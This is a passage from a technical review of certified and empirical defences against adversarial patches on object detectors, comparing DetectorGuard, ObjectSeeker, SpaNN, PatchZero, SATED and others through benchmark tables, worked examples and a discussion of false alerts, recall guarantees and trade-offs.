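### How much the guarantee covers

The table gives results (%) with YOLOv4 as the base detector. The false alert rates and certified recalls are at confidence thresholds that give a clean recall of 0.8 on VOC and KITTI and 0.6 on COCO. The patch is 32 by 32 pixels, and the images are 416 by 416 for VOC and COCO and 224 by 740 for KITTI. Xiang and Mittal checked certification on 500 images from each dataset because testing every patch position is slow.

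| Measure | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, YOLOv4 alone | 92.9 | 73.6 | 93.1 |
| AP with DetectorGuard | 92.4 | 73.4 | 92.4 |
| False alert rate | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | 24.6 | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| Certified recall, patch close to the object | 18.6 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| Certified recall, patch over the object | 7.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Out of 1,000 objects on VOC, the system finds 800 on clean images. For only 75 of them, it can guarantee that no single patch placed over the object will hide it without triggering an alert.

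Certified recall is a lower limit, so an attacker may not be able to hide the other 725 objects. An object fails certification if even one patch position might hide it, and a real attacker may not be able to reach that position. But an operator can't assume those objects are safe. Apart from certification, Xiang and Mittal show an actual attack on only three images, all with fairly large objects. YOLOv4 missed every object, while the map still marked them.

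Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because about 15% of VOC objects and 45% of COCO objects are smaller in area than the patch, which could cover many of them completely. Guarantees are more common for large objects. Around 60% of dogs on VOC, for example, have a guarantee against a patch close to them.

The results for distant patches suggest that the map misses most objects even without an attack, which is a bigger problem. A "far" patch is at least eight features from the object, so no window can contain both, and the patch can't lower the map's totals on the object. Certification then depends almost entirely on whether the clean map contains a large enough cluster.

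To isolate errors in the map, Xiang and Mittal also used a hypothetical base detector that finds every object on clean images. With this detector, certified recall against far patches on VOC was only 28.6%. For about seven objects in ten, the map's signal was evidently too weak to support a guarantee.

Two further tests with the hypothetical detector fit this explanation. In a trial on 50 images, adding a second 32-by-32-pixel patch left certified recall at 27.3% for far patches but lowered it from 8.7% to 3.1% for patches over the object. Shrinking a single patch from 32 by 32 to 8 by 8 pixels raised certified recall by only 2.0 points for close patches and 2.8 points for patches over the object. A better map would therefore help more than a limit on the patch.

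### How the confidence threshold changes the number of alerts

DetectorGuard's false alert rate also depends on the base detector's confidence threshold, which does not affect the map. Raising this threshold removes boxes, and any active region of the map that loses its only box becomes unexplained.

In the ten-object image from earlier sections, suppose the robust map marks the objects scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.48 and 0.35, and the background under the false box scored 0.40. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, every marked region has a box, and DetectorGuard reports eight correct boxes and three spurious ones. At 0.5, the boxes scored 0.48, 0.40 and 0.35 disappear, leaving three marked regions without a box. DetectorGuard therefore raises an alert on an unattacked image, and the operator receives no boxes.

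With DetectorGuard, the operator loses all eight correct detections when the threshold is raised from 0.3 to 0.5. The same change would have removed two spurious boxes and added two misses if DetectorGuard had not been used.

Errors in the two systems can also cancel out. In the example, the false box on the background at 0.3 prevents the map's mistake there from causing an alert.

Certified recall also gets worse as the confidence threshold rises, because the program can certify only objects that the base detector finds on the clean image. A low confidence threshold therefore improves both certified recall and the false alert rate, but it produces more spurious boxes. This suits an operator who has already chosen a low threshold because misses would do serious harm. An operator who tunes the two thresholds together could also use the reduction in false alerts to lower T and certify more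 objects.

Xiang and Mittal used the hypothetical perfect detector to choose T = 32, aiming to keep the false alert rate on VOC below 1%. The rate was 0.9% with that detector but 4.0% with YOLOv4 at a clean recall of 0.8.

The difference suggests that about three quarters of YOLOv4's false alerts came from real objects it had missed. These alerts count as false because nobody had attacked the image, yet they correctly warn of a missed object. The estimate is rough, because a real detector can have a lower false alert rate than the perfect one. On COCO, Faster R-CNN's rate was 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for the perfect detector, probably because some of Faster R-CNN's extra boxes covered background regions that the map had marked.

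### Whether the robustness is free

Xiang and Mittal describe DetectorGuard's robustness as "free", meaning that it has a negligible effect on performance on clean images. They report that AP falls by less than one point, and by half a point on VOC with YOLOv4.

AP is a poor measure of the harm from false alerts. On an image with a false alert, the evaluation counts every object as missed and no box as spurious, so recall falls but precision is largely unaffected. AP also covers very low confidence thresholds, at which the base detector reports so many boxes that few active regions lack one. False alerts are rarest at these thresholds, so the precision-recall curve extends to almost the same recall as it did without the defence. AP therefore barely changes, even if false alerts are common at the threshold the operator uses.

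A false alert rate of 4.0% means that the detector returns an alert instead of boxes for one clean image in 25. A camera that processes ten images a second would produce a false alert every 2.5 seconds on average. The alerts would probably come in bursts because successive video frames look alike, but a driver still could not take over that often.

When attacks are rare, almost all alerts are false. If one image in 10,000 is under attack and DetectorGuard catches that attack, the operator receives about 400 false alerts for each true one. Operators are likely to start ignoring the alerts. Most of the alerts may still be caused by objects the detector missed, but an alert alone does not show the operator where to look.

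Newer base detectors did not solve the problem of false alerts. Xiang and colleagues retested DetectorGuard for their later paper, *ObjectSeeker*, and found a false alert rate on VOC of 5.2% with the YOLOR detector and 3.6% with one based on the Swin Transformer.

Xiang and Mittal reply that alerts are useful where someone can take over, as when an autonomous car returns control to its driver. They accept that a system that always detects correctly without abstaining would be better, but leave building one to future work. They also suggest extending DetectorGuard to video and running it on only some of the frames, which would reduce computation and false alerts. But in the *ObjectSeeker* paper, they and their co-authors write that such alerts can make the system worse to use.

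An attacker can also trigger DetectorGuard's alerts deliberately. Clipping limits how far a patch can lower values in the map, but not how far it can raise them. A patch could create a large active region on empty road, and the resulting alert would force the car to hand over control. The alert would be correct, since there is an attack, but the attacker may only want to stop the car.

Capping the scores from above as well would limit this. According to the tests in *PatchGuard*, a cap of 15 would lower BagNet-33's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 87.1%, and a cap of 5 to 84.7%.

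DetectorGuard adds little running time if two graphics processors are available. On VOC, YOLOv4 takes 54.0 milliseconds per image, the map takes 48.5 and the matching step takes 0.2. Two processors can run the detector and the map side by side, so DetectorGuard takes 54.2 milliseconds in total. On one processor, it takes nearly twice as long as YOLOv4 alone.

The word "free" is most accurate for the boxes that DetectorGuard outputs when it raises no alert, because these are the base detector's boxes, unchanged. The rules tolerate a map that misses objects, which allowed Xiang and Mittal to keep clean AP high. They acknowledge that these misses also limit certified recall. DetectorGuard thus avoids most of the usual loss of clean accuracy by leaving most objects without a guarantee.

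### What happens to fabricated boxes

DetectorGuard does not stop fabrication attacks. If an attacker makes the base detector report an object on empty road, the map shows nothing there, but DetectorGuard treats this as a benign mismatch and keeps the false box.

As a separate remedy, Xiang and Mittal propose running a robust image classifier on the part of the image inside each reported box. If the classifier finds only background, the program deletes the box. Otherwise, the program keeps the box and gives it the classifier's label, which could also correct a label changed by an attack.

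This should work best on large false boxes where the patch fills only a small area, because most of the classifier's input is ordinary background. If the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may classify it as an object. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because the box at least marks the patch, and a patch has no correct class. An operator would still have to deal with a spurious box, and a car might brake for it.

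They describe the remedy as a strong empirical defence, but they do not prove that it works or report any tests. The remedy could also increase missed detections on clean images, since every real object the classifier mistakes for background would lose its box.

A more serious problem is that the proposed filter changes the final output after DetectorGuard has decided whether to raise an alert. Suppose an attacker hides a pedestrian and fabricates a large box that covers the pedestrian and a wide area of road. The box explains the pedestrian's active points, so DetectorGuard raises no alert. The filter then finds mostly background in the box and deletes it. This leaves no box on the pedestrian and no alert, even if the pedestrian was certified.

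Running the filter for spurious boxes before the matching step would close this gap. But each real box the filter wrongly deleted could then leave an active region unexplained, so the false alert rate on clean images would probably rise.

### Using many thresholds instead of one

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) argue in *SpaNN* that relying on a single binarisation threshold is brittle, because an attacker who knows the threshold can design a patch that looks normal at that setting. DetectorGuard's proof rules this out only for certified objects, and the large majority of objects are not certified.

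SpaNN detects the patch itself. It takes the features from the detector's first layer and binarises them at 20 cut-offs, from 0% to 95% of the strongest activation in the image. At each cut-off, it records the number of active points, the number of clusters, and the average and spread of the distances within clusters. A small neural network then scores the image between 0 and 1 based on how these 80 numbers change from one cut-off to the next. Patches tend to produce dense groups of strong activations, which shrink and split differently from those in an ordinary scene as the cut-off rises.

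On VOC, SpaNN classified 86.1% of images correctly as attacked or clean when each attacked object carried a single patch that disrupted detection. Themis, an older method with fixed cut-offs, reached 80.5%. With two patches per object, SpaNN reached 91.2% and Themis 83.5%. SpaNN's accuracy improved little beyond ten cut-offs and was only slightly lower with four.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who designed patches both to hide people and to lower SpaNN's score. As the attacker gave more weight to avoiding SpaNN, the patches' ability to hide people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. This is encouraging, but it covers one kind of attack on YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, and a better search might find a patch that both hides people and avoids SpaNN.

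SpaNN can warn of a patch that has failed to hide anything, so the operator knows about the threat before a more effective patch succeeds. DetectorGuard raises no alert in that case unless the patch leaves an active region without a box. An operator who cares only about hidden objects would find many of SpaNN's warnings unnecessary. Finding patches reliably also does not guarantee that objects are well protected. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately among the defences it compared, but NutNet was best at preventing attacks from succeeding.

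## The view that hidden objects should be recovered from masked images

After an alert from DetectorGuard, the operator knows that an object may be hidden but not where it is. Xiang and colleagues built ObjectSeeker to return a box around the hidden object instead. In *CrossCert*'s terms for classifiers, this is closer to certified recovery than certified detection.

A patch can influence a detector only through the pixels it occupies. Blacking out all of those pixels removes the patch's effect, and an ordinary detector can then search the rest of the image for objects. The difficulty is that the patch's location is unknown.

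### Removing a patch without finding it

If the operator knew that the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels, the program could try a mask of that size at every position, and one of them would cover the patch. But a mask of that size could not fully cover a larger patch. ObjectSeeker instead draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, which Xiang and colleagues call halves although they are rarely equal. The program blacks out each part in turn, producing 4k masked images, and runs the detector on each image. With the default k of 30, the detector runs on 120 masked images and the original.

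Any line that does not cross the patch has the whole patch on one side, so blacking out that side removes the patch. The program needs no information about the patch's shape, size or position. However, a patch shaped like a thin strip between opposite corners of the image would cross every line, so no mask would remove all of it.

Removing the patch helps only if enough of the object remains visible. Take an image of 620 by 620 pixels, with lines every 20 pixels. A person fills columns 250 to 450 and rows 100 to 500, counting from the top left. A square patch on the person's chest covers columns 310 to 372 and rows 270 to 332, which is 1% of the image. These are the nearest lines that miss the patch:

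| Line | Side blacked out | Share of the person's box still visible |
|---|---|---|
| Column 300 | Right | 25% |
| Column 380 | Left | 35% |
| Row 260 | Below | 40% |
| Row 340 | Above | 40% |

The patch covers less than 5% of the person's box, but every mask that removes it also removes at least 60% of the box, so the detector must recognise the person from what remains. If the patch were beside the person and a line separated them, one mask would remove the patch and leave the whole person visible.

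### Merging the boxes

Xiang and colleagues call detections on the original image "base boxes" and detections on the masked images "masked boxes". On an unattacked photograph of a motorbike, the detector might produce one base box and dozens of masked boxes, many covering only part of the motorbike. Reporting them all would make precision very low.

Ordinary NMS would leave many of these duplicates. A masked box covering the left 40% of the motorbike has an IoU of only 0.4 with the full box, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would keep it. ObjectSeeker therefore uses intersection over area (IoA) instead, the share of the masked box that lies inside the base box. The IoA of this masked box is 1.

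The program deletes a masked box if its IoA with a base box of the same class exceeds a filtering threshold τ (0.6 by default). It then groups remaining masked boxes that overlap heavily and merges each group into one box that covers them all. The output is every base box plus the merged boxes.

If the base detector has found everything, usually only the base boxes remain. If a patch makes the base detector miss the motorbike, the program has no base box that would make it delete the masked boxes, so it reports the merged box.

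### Why an attacker cannot delete the recovered box

An attacker cannot influence masked images that don't contain the patch. But the attacker can still manipulate the base boxes, and might fabricate one to make the program delete a good masked box. The proof shows that any such base box must cover part of the object.

Write |b_m| for the area of the masked box and |b_gt| for the area of the object's true box. To delete the masked box, a base box must share an area of more than |b_m| × τ with it. Some of that shared area may lie outside the object, but no more than the part of the masked box that lies outside the object. The rest must be on the object. The base box therefore covers more than this share of the object:

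(|b_m| × τ − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt|

For example, suppose a masked box of 100 pixels lies within an object of 200 pixels, and τ is 0.6. A base box that deletes the masked box must share more than 60 pixels with it. Those pixels are all on the object, so the base box covers more than 30% of the object. If no base box deletes the masked box, the masked box covers 50% of the object, and merging can only increase that. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 30%. If 20 of the masked box's 100 pixels lay outside the object, the guaranteed coverage would be 20%.

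To certify an object, the program checks that for every permitted patch position there is a masked image that hides the whole patch and on which the detector produces a box of the right class with a high enough guarantee. The detector's output on that image is the same whatever the attacker puts in the patch. The proof therefore works for any detector, without retraining it or analysing the network or its NMS step.

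### How little the default certificate requires

The evaluator chooses how much of the object the guarantee must cover. Xiang and colleagues call this share T and set it to 0 by default, as in DetectorGuard, so covering any part of the object is enough if the label is right. With τ at 0.6, a masked box can support a certificate even if more than half of it lies outside the object.

Stricter requirements reduce certified recall considerably, especially for patches placed over the object. On PASCAL VOC with the YOLOR detector, certified recall against such a patch is 18.0% at T = 0 but only 4.35% when averaged over all values of T. For patches close to the object, it drops from 46.7% to 25.7%, and for distant patches from 58.9% to 34.5%.

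Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, while a robot steering around large obstacles may need a higher value. On KITTI, the default gives a certified recall of 82.3% against distant patches, which is higher than the clean recall of 80%. This is possible because a box on a small part of a car can satisfy the certificate but fail the usual IoU test.

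### What each threshold trades

ObjectSeeker has separate confidence thresholds for base boxes and masked boxes. Lowering the masked-box threshold certifies more objects, because more partly visible objects produce a box. Lowering it also adds false boxes, because any masked box without a matching base box goes into the output.

Rare mistakes add up over 120 masked images. If each image had an independent 1% chance of adding a false box, the chance of at least one would be 70%. The true figure should be lower, because neighbouring masked images differ only by a narrow strip and tend to produce the same mistakes, which the program then merges. Even so, this helps explain why Xiang and colleagues chose strict thresholds for masked boxes. For YOLOR on VOC, their formula amounts to

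masked threshold = 0.8 + 0.2 × base threshold

Lowering the base threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore lowers the masked threshold only from 0.90 to 0.82. The COCO experiments use a different formula and keep the masked threshold at 0.7 or above. Once it reaches 0.7, lowering the base threshold further adds base boxes but doesn't help certify more objects, so certified recall on COCO stops rising after clean recall passes 70%.

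ObjectSeeker's certificate, unlike DetectorGuard's, depends on the masked threshold and not directly on the base threshold, so an operator could lower only the masked threshold.

Lowering the filtering threshold τ deletes more duplicates and raises AP, but weakens the guarantee. In the example with the 200-pixel object, halving τ to 0.3 reduces the guaranteed coverage from 30% to 15%. If the evaluator requires 20% coverage, a masked box wholly inside the object must cover more than a third of it when τ is 0.6, and more than two thirds when τ is 0.3. With this requirement, Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall dropped sharply as they lowered τ, though the drop was smaller at T = 0.

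Adding lines lets a mask end closer to the patch, so more of the object stays visible. It lowers AP by less than half a point but requires more computation, and certified recall barely improves beyond 30 lines in each direction.

### Results compared with DetectorGuard

The table compares two defences, ObjectSeeker (OS) and DetectorGuard (DG), with YOLOR as the base detector and one square patch covering 1% of the image. Certified recall is given at a clean recall of 0.8 on VOC and KITTI and 0.6 on COCO. All figures in the table are percentages.

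| Measure | VOC, OS | VOC, DG | COCO, OS | COCO, DG | KITTI, OS | KITTI, DG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP on clean images | 92.9 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 69.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| False alert rate | No alerts | 5.2 | No alerts | 2.4 | No alerts | 0.2 |
| Certified recall, patch far from the object | 58.9 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 24.2 |
| Certified recall, patch close to the object | 46.7 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 8.0 | 48.9 | 8.3 |
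| Certified recall, patch over the object | 18.0 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

DetectorGuard's figures differ from those in the previous section because this retest used another base detector, a larger patch and a different definition of "far".

ObjectSeeker certifies more objects than DetectorGuard on every dataset and at every patch position, with about the same AP. Its certificates also cover the class label, which DetectorGuard's do not. When Xiang and colleagues dropped the label requirement to make the comparison fairer, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC rose to 61.9%, 49.8% and 21.5%. ObjectSeeker lowers YOLOR's AP on VOC by 1.4 points, from 94.3% without a defence.

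Patches over the object remain a serious weakness. Of 1,000 VOC objects, the defended detector finds 800 on clean images, but when the patch may be anywhere, it can guarantee finding some part of only 180. As with DetectorGuard, part of this shortfall is unavoidable because 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects are smaller than the patch.

Patches that do not touch the object are a much smaller problem, even when they are large. Increasing the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed certified recall for close and distant patches, but gradually lowered it for patches over the object. Shape mattered less than size, with certified recall for patches over the object ranging from 16.8% to 21.3% against rectangles with the same area as the square.

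A base detector's AP is not a good predictor of its performance with ObjectSeeker. On VOC, a detector based on the Swin Transformer had a slightly lower AP than YOLOR without a defence, but with ObjectSeeker its certified recall against distant patches was 68.0%, while YOLOR's was 58.9%. On COCO, the Swin-based detector reached only 34.9% and YOLOR reached 41.5%. An operator choosing a detector for ObjectSeeker should therefore test how well each candidate recognises objects in masked images.

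### The cost of running the detector many times

By default, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times for each image, while DetectorGuard roughly doubles the computation. Xiang and colleagues found that DetectorGuard certified more objects when the computing budget was less than about 20 times the undefended detector's. With a larger budget, ObjectSeeker did much better.

Several processors can share the work because the masked images do not depend on each other. With ten lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker took 770.6 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117.4 on eight. Reducing the image size from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut this to 39.6 milliseconds, or about 25 images a second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. Reducing the size again to 320 pixels lowered certified recall to 41.2%.

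The loss at 25 images a second may look small only because these figures appear to be for distant patches, where ten lines are enough. The lines are about 9% of the image apart, and a distant patch is by definition more than 10% away from the object, so at least one line always falls between the two. A patch on the object needs more closely spaced lines, and the faster setting could lose more there.

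### More than one patch

When there is a patch on each side of an object, a single mask may be unable to remove both without covering the object. Xiang and colleagues extended ObjectSeeker to two patches by combining masks in pairs. One mask can black out everything to the left of the object while another blacks out everything to the right, leaving the strip that contains the object visible. Their 40 starting masks give up to 820 combinations for two patches and would give up to 11,480 for three.

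In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches close to it and 5.1% for patches over it. The test covered only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, because there were too many to check them all. These figures may be too high, since an object that passed at every sampled pair could fail at another.

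*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* measured performance under actual attacks instead of certified recall. With YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker's AP for people was 69.2% with one patch and 68.9% with two, compared with about 32% and 30% without a defence. The benchmark gives no ObjectSeeker result for three patches, and describes the computation ObjectSeeker requires as growing exponentially with the number of patches.

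The best defences without certificates reached about 87% with one patch. However, the attack in this comparison was not tailored to each defence, and certificates are most valuable against attacks that are. ObjectSeeker also loses AP when it recovers only part of an object, even if the certificate holds. DetectorGuard's AP of 68.5% is harder to interpret because it never adds a box, so the benchmark must have somehow credited its alerts.

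*DisPatch* (2025) reports that ObjectSeeker's performance fell significantly in tests on photographs of people, most of which contained several patches. An attacker can also cover the whole scene with an adversarial texture, so that every line across the image has the attack on both sides. When Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Adversarial Background*, a small YOLOv5 model's recall for people dropped by 43 points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker.

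### Whether an extra box is better than an alert

Xiang and colleagues count ObjectSeeker's lack of alerts as an advantage. A false box leaves the correct boxes in place, unlike a false alert.

In the ten-object image from earlier sections, with a confidence threshold of 0.3 and penalties of 9 for a miss and 1 for a spurious box, the detector's errors give a total penalty of 21. If DetectorGuard raises a false alert and nobody responds, all ten objects count as missed and the penalty rises to 90. At a false alert rate of 5.2%, this adds an average of 3.6 per image. ObjectSeeker could add more than three spurious boxes to every image and still increase the penalty by less.

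An alert does much less harm if someone is ready to take over. If each false alert is only as bad as ten spurious boxes, false alerts do as much harm on average as 0.52 spurious boxes per image, and ObjectSeeker is better only if it adds fewer than that. Its small drop in AP doesn't show whether it does.

Under attack, an ObjectSeeker box may give the operator little more information than an alert does. An attacker could make the base detector report one "person" box that covers the entire image. Every masked box on a person would lie inside it, so the program would delete them all. The certificate would still hold, because the remaining box covers every pedestrian completely, but the operator would know only that a person was somewhere in the image.

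Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee permits such boxes. They show that, under this definition, a defence that raises alerts could get a guarantee without alerts by replacing each alert with one image-sized box for every class. Conversely, ObjectSeeker could raise an alert whenever a masked box remained after filtering and still certify the same objects. Its higher certified recall must therefore come from its use of masked images, not from its lack of alerts.

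The two approaches still differ on clean images. An unmatched masked box may be a reasonable detection of a real object that the base detector missed, and such a detection is more useful than an alert.

An image-sized box cannot meet a guarantee based on IoU, because its IoU with any ordinary object is low. Xiang and colleagues offer a variant of ObjectSeeker with such a guarantee, but only against distant patches. Because the mask should barely affect masked boxes well away from the blacked-out area, the variant treats these boxes separately and deletes one only if its IoU with another box exceeds 0.8. If the deleted box fits the object perfectly, the other box must also have an IoU above 0.8 with the object. With YOLOR, this variant guaranteed an IoU above 0.5 for 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, with almost the same AP as ObjectSeeker. Xiang and colleagues describe an IoU guarantee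 as significantly harder to achieve for patches close to or over the object.

### Fabricated boxes and later certificates

ObjectSeeker doesn't protect against fabrication attacks. It keeps every base box, including false ones. The patch also remains visible in many of the masked images, where it can create more false boxes. Xiang and colleagues suggest the same remedy as for DetectorGuard, a classifier that checks each reported box, but it has no guarantee in either case.

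As with DetectorGuard, running the classifier last could undo the protection. Comparison with an image-sized "person" box could remove a pedestrian's masked boxes, and the classifier could then delete the "person" box, leaving the pedestrian undetected. Running the classifier on the base boxes before comparing them with the masked boxes would avoid this. The certificate would be no weaker, because it holds for any set of base boxes, and a real object whose base box was wrongly deleted could still be recovered from its masked boxes. But false boxes from the masked images would remain, and using the classifier to delete them could also delete masked boxes that the certificate relies on.

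More recent certificates for detectors are still narrow. Lébé and colleagues review a 2025 method that Nirala and Sarkar used to certify a runway detector based on YOLOv2. It calculates how far the network's outputs can move when every pixel changes slightly, but they applied it only to image crops of 128 by 128 pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate the worst possible IoU, but only for detectors that find a single object. Lébé and colleagues list no method designed specifically to rule out fabricated boxes. Median smoothing can limit how many boxes an attacker adds, but only for changes far smaller than a patch.

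Certified masking has advanced further for image classifiers than for object detectors. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) choose masks that together cover every possible patch position a set number of times. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than that of an earlier masking defence. A classifier has to recover only one label per image, so this method does not address how to merge boxes or limit false ones.

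## The view that the patch should be found and erased

ObjectSeeker removes a patch without finding it, so it has to black out large parts of the image and run the detector 121 times. A program that could find the patch would need to erase only the patch, leaving most of each object visible. An ordinary detector could then process the image once, at its usual confidence threshold.

In *PatchZero*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN with patches of 120 by 120 pixels at random positions in PASCAL VOC photographs, which reduced AP from 76.4% to 10.9%. When they used the known location of each patch to erase exactly its pixels, AP rose to 68.8%. This recovered 88% of the loss without changing the detector or its threshold. Much of the remaining loss probably came from objects that the patches had covered.

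Erasing patches can also stop fabrication attacks, which DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker do not. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the benchmark from the last two sections, includes a patch that detectors mistake for a person. In images without people, two patch-erasing defences, PAD and NutNet, reduced AP for these false people to zero on all six detectors tested.

### From a score map to a repaired image

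Most of these defences follow the same steps:

1. Score each pixel or region by how likely it is to belong to a patch.
2. Binarise the scores to get a mask of the suspected patch.
3. Grow or complete the mask, in case it covers only part of the patch.
4. Fill the masked area with a flat colour or with plausible background.
5. Run the unchanged detector on the result.

PatchZero finds patches with a segmentation network, which labels individual pixels. Xu and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of attacked and clean images. PatchZero masks the pixels that score above 0.5, enlarges the mask by a few pixels because the network sometimes misses the border of a patch, and fills it with the dataset's average colour. Against patches designed to fool only the detector, PatchZero reached an AP of 66.1%, close to the 68.8% for a perfect mask. It lowered AP on clean images by about one point.

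Segment and Complete (SAC), which Liu, Levine and colleagues published in 2022, is similar. A network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, and a second step completes the mask using assumptions about the patch's shape. This can repair a ragged mask of a square patch, but the assumptions may not hold for other shapes.

### A second pair of errors

If the program that looks for patches misses one, the attack still works. If it marks ordinary content as a patch, it erases part of the scene, and the detector may then miss a real object even in an image that nobody has attacked. This second error is called a false patch below, to distinguish it from a spurious detection.

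The cut-off for the mask trades missed patches against false ones. Suppose an attacker wears a patch of 60 by 60 pixels. The program gives the central 40 by 40 pixels a score of 0.9 and the strip around them 0.4. In a clean image, someone wears a patterned shirt that scores 0.48. The detector can find the attacker only if the whole patch is erased, but a cut-off low enough to erase the strip also erases the shirt, leaving too little of its wearer for a confident detection.

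| Mask threshold | Share of patch erased | Attacker | Patterned shirt | Wearer of the shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | Missed | Kept | Found |
| 0.45 | 44% | Missed | Erased | Missed |
| 0.35 | 100% | Found | Erased | Missed |

The detector can't find both people at any threshold, because the shirt looks more like a patch than the edge of the real patch does. Growing the mask can solve this problem. At a threshold of 0.5, extending the mask by 10 pixels in every direction covers the whole patch without covering the shirt, while extending it by 3 pixels covers only 59% of the patch. Growing the mask doesn't help if a patch scores below the threshold everywhere, and it also enlarges any false patches.

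The right choice also depends on how common attacks are. If one person in 1,000 carries a patch and 20 wear such shirts, lowering the patch-finding threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 finds one more person but misses 20 others. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold might recover some of the 20 from their heads and legs, but as usual it would also add spurious boxes.

### When the patch is missed

If a defence misses the patch, the attack can keep its full effect. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested SAC against four kinds of patch on stop signs from COCO. The attacks succeeded in 37.5% to 85.1% of the images, and SAC changed none of these rates. On people, SAC cut the success rate of a square patch from 58.7% to 12.4%, but that of a rectangular patch only from 68.5% to 63.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that SAC was designed mainly for square patches with fine texture, and that realistic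 patches with irregular shapes can defeat it.

Training on more varied patches can help, but it is not enough on its own for every defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that SAC's AP against a patch called AdvCloak rose from 4.2% to 71.3% after retraining on a large set of other patches. The same retraining raised the AP of another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

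Patches that resemble natural pictures, such as a dog, are harder to find but do less damage. In the benchmark, an undefended detector's AP averaged 73.5% under one such attack (GNAP) and 33.9% under a noise-like patch (AdvPatch). SAC did not raise AP against the dog picture, and a defence called DIFFender lowered it by six points.

### False patches that average precision can hide

Developers usually test whether a defence restores AP under attack and whether it lowers AP on clean images. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests don't account for false patches. It shows street scenes in which existing defences erased faces and shop windows while the detector still found the pedestrians.

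Jing and colleagues measure missed and false patches separately. They count a patch as found if the mask covers at least half of it, and an image as having a false patch if the wrongly marked area is more than a tenth of the correctly marked area. The table gives results (%) on INRIA Person, a set of photographs of people, for a flower-shaped patch and another labelled P1. SATED is the defence they propose.

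| Defence | Flower patches found | Images with false patches | P1 patches found | Images with false patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Jedi | 5.2 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| PAD | 55.2 | 87.5 | 71.0 | 93.1 |
| NutNet | 85.4 | 99.7 | 7.7 | 95.1 |
| SATED | 84.8 | 1.0 | 81.4 | 1.0 |

SAC and Jedi mark few false patches largely because they mark little at all, and they miss almost every real patch. NutNet finds most flower patches but wrongly marks other content in nearly every image. PAD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, has a similar problem.

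Clean AP barely reflects this. With Faster R-CNN, it falls only from 97.1% to 97.0% under either PAD or NutNet. However, the false-patch rates come from attacked images, so they do not show how much either defence erases from clean ones. AP is also measured only on people, so erasing a shop window cannot lower it. An operator who needs to detect only people could reasonably accept such erasures, but not one who also needs to read signs or identify faces.

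The AP scores under the flower attack are stronger evidence that false patches can hide people. Without a defence, AP was 79.7% for Faster R-CNN, 94.2% for a small YOLOv8 model and 90.8% for DETR. With NutNet, AP fell to 72.8%, 86.2% and 77.8%, even though NutNet found 85% of the patches. AP probably fell because NutNet erased parts of people along with the patches.

### Asking a language model what belongs in the scene

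Jing and colleagues blame most false patch detections on programs that judge texture or colour without understanding the scene. SATED therefore gives the image to a multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text. The prompt describes a patch as a limited area that is meant to mislead a vision system and whose content and style do not fit its surroundings. The model scans the image for candidates and checks whether each one is related to the scene around it. If it is, the model checks again whether it is really a patch.

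For each patch it confirms, the model returns a box and a point inside it. SAM 2, a general segmentation model, turns these into an exact mask, and an image generator fills the masked area, guided by an instruction from the language model. None of these models needs training on patches. SATED also has no map of patch scores to threshold, so an operator who wanted fewer missed patches would probably have to reword the prompt.

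On YOLOv8, SATED achieved an AP of at least 90.6% against all eleven patches in the main test, compared with a low of 50.1% without a defence. SATED still missed about 35% of patches with the cartoon design Ivysaur, so a low false-patch rate did not guarantee that it found every kind of patch.

The extra check on whether a candidate fits the scene helped less than its prominence in the design suggests. Removing it raised the share of images with false patches from 4.9% to 5.2% for Ivysaur and from 0.3% to 1.7% for another patch, P3. Even without the check, SATED had far fewer false patches than PAD or NutNet, so most of its advantage seems to come from the language model's first scan.

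The way SATED fills the hole also appears to matter. When Jing and colleagues filled the masks with black instead, AP fell by 1.5 to 13.3 points, depending on the patch. In the benchmark, the choice of fill made little difference overall, and black worked better than grey. The results may differ because of the patches or masks used. Realistic filling also has a risk, because a generator that painted a person into the hole would create a spurious detection.

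### Finding more patches at the cost of more false ones

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a more conventional defence. APEX runs the detector at a low confidence threshold of 0.1 and crops the image around each box. A small patch barely affects the statistics of a whole photograph but stands out in a crop.

APEX then makes two maps of each crop. For the first, it blurs the crop and marks areas whose pixel values are hard to predict from their neighbours, since a patch often still looks out of place without fine detail. The second marks abrupt changes in the direction or strength of edges. APEX averages the two maps and binarises the result at the 85th percentile.

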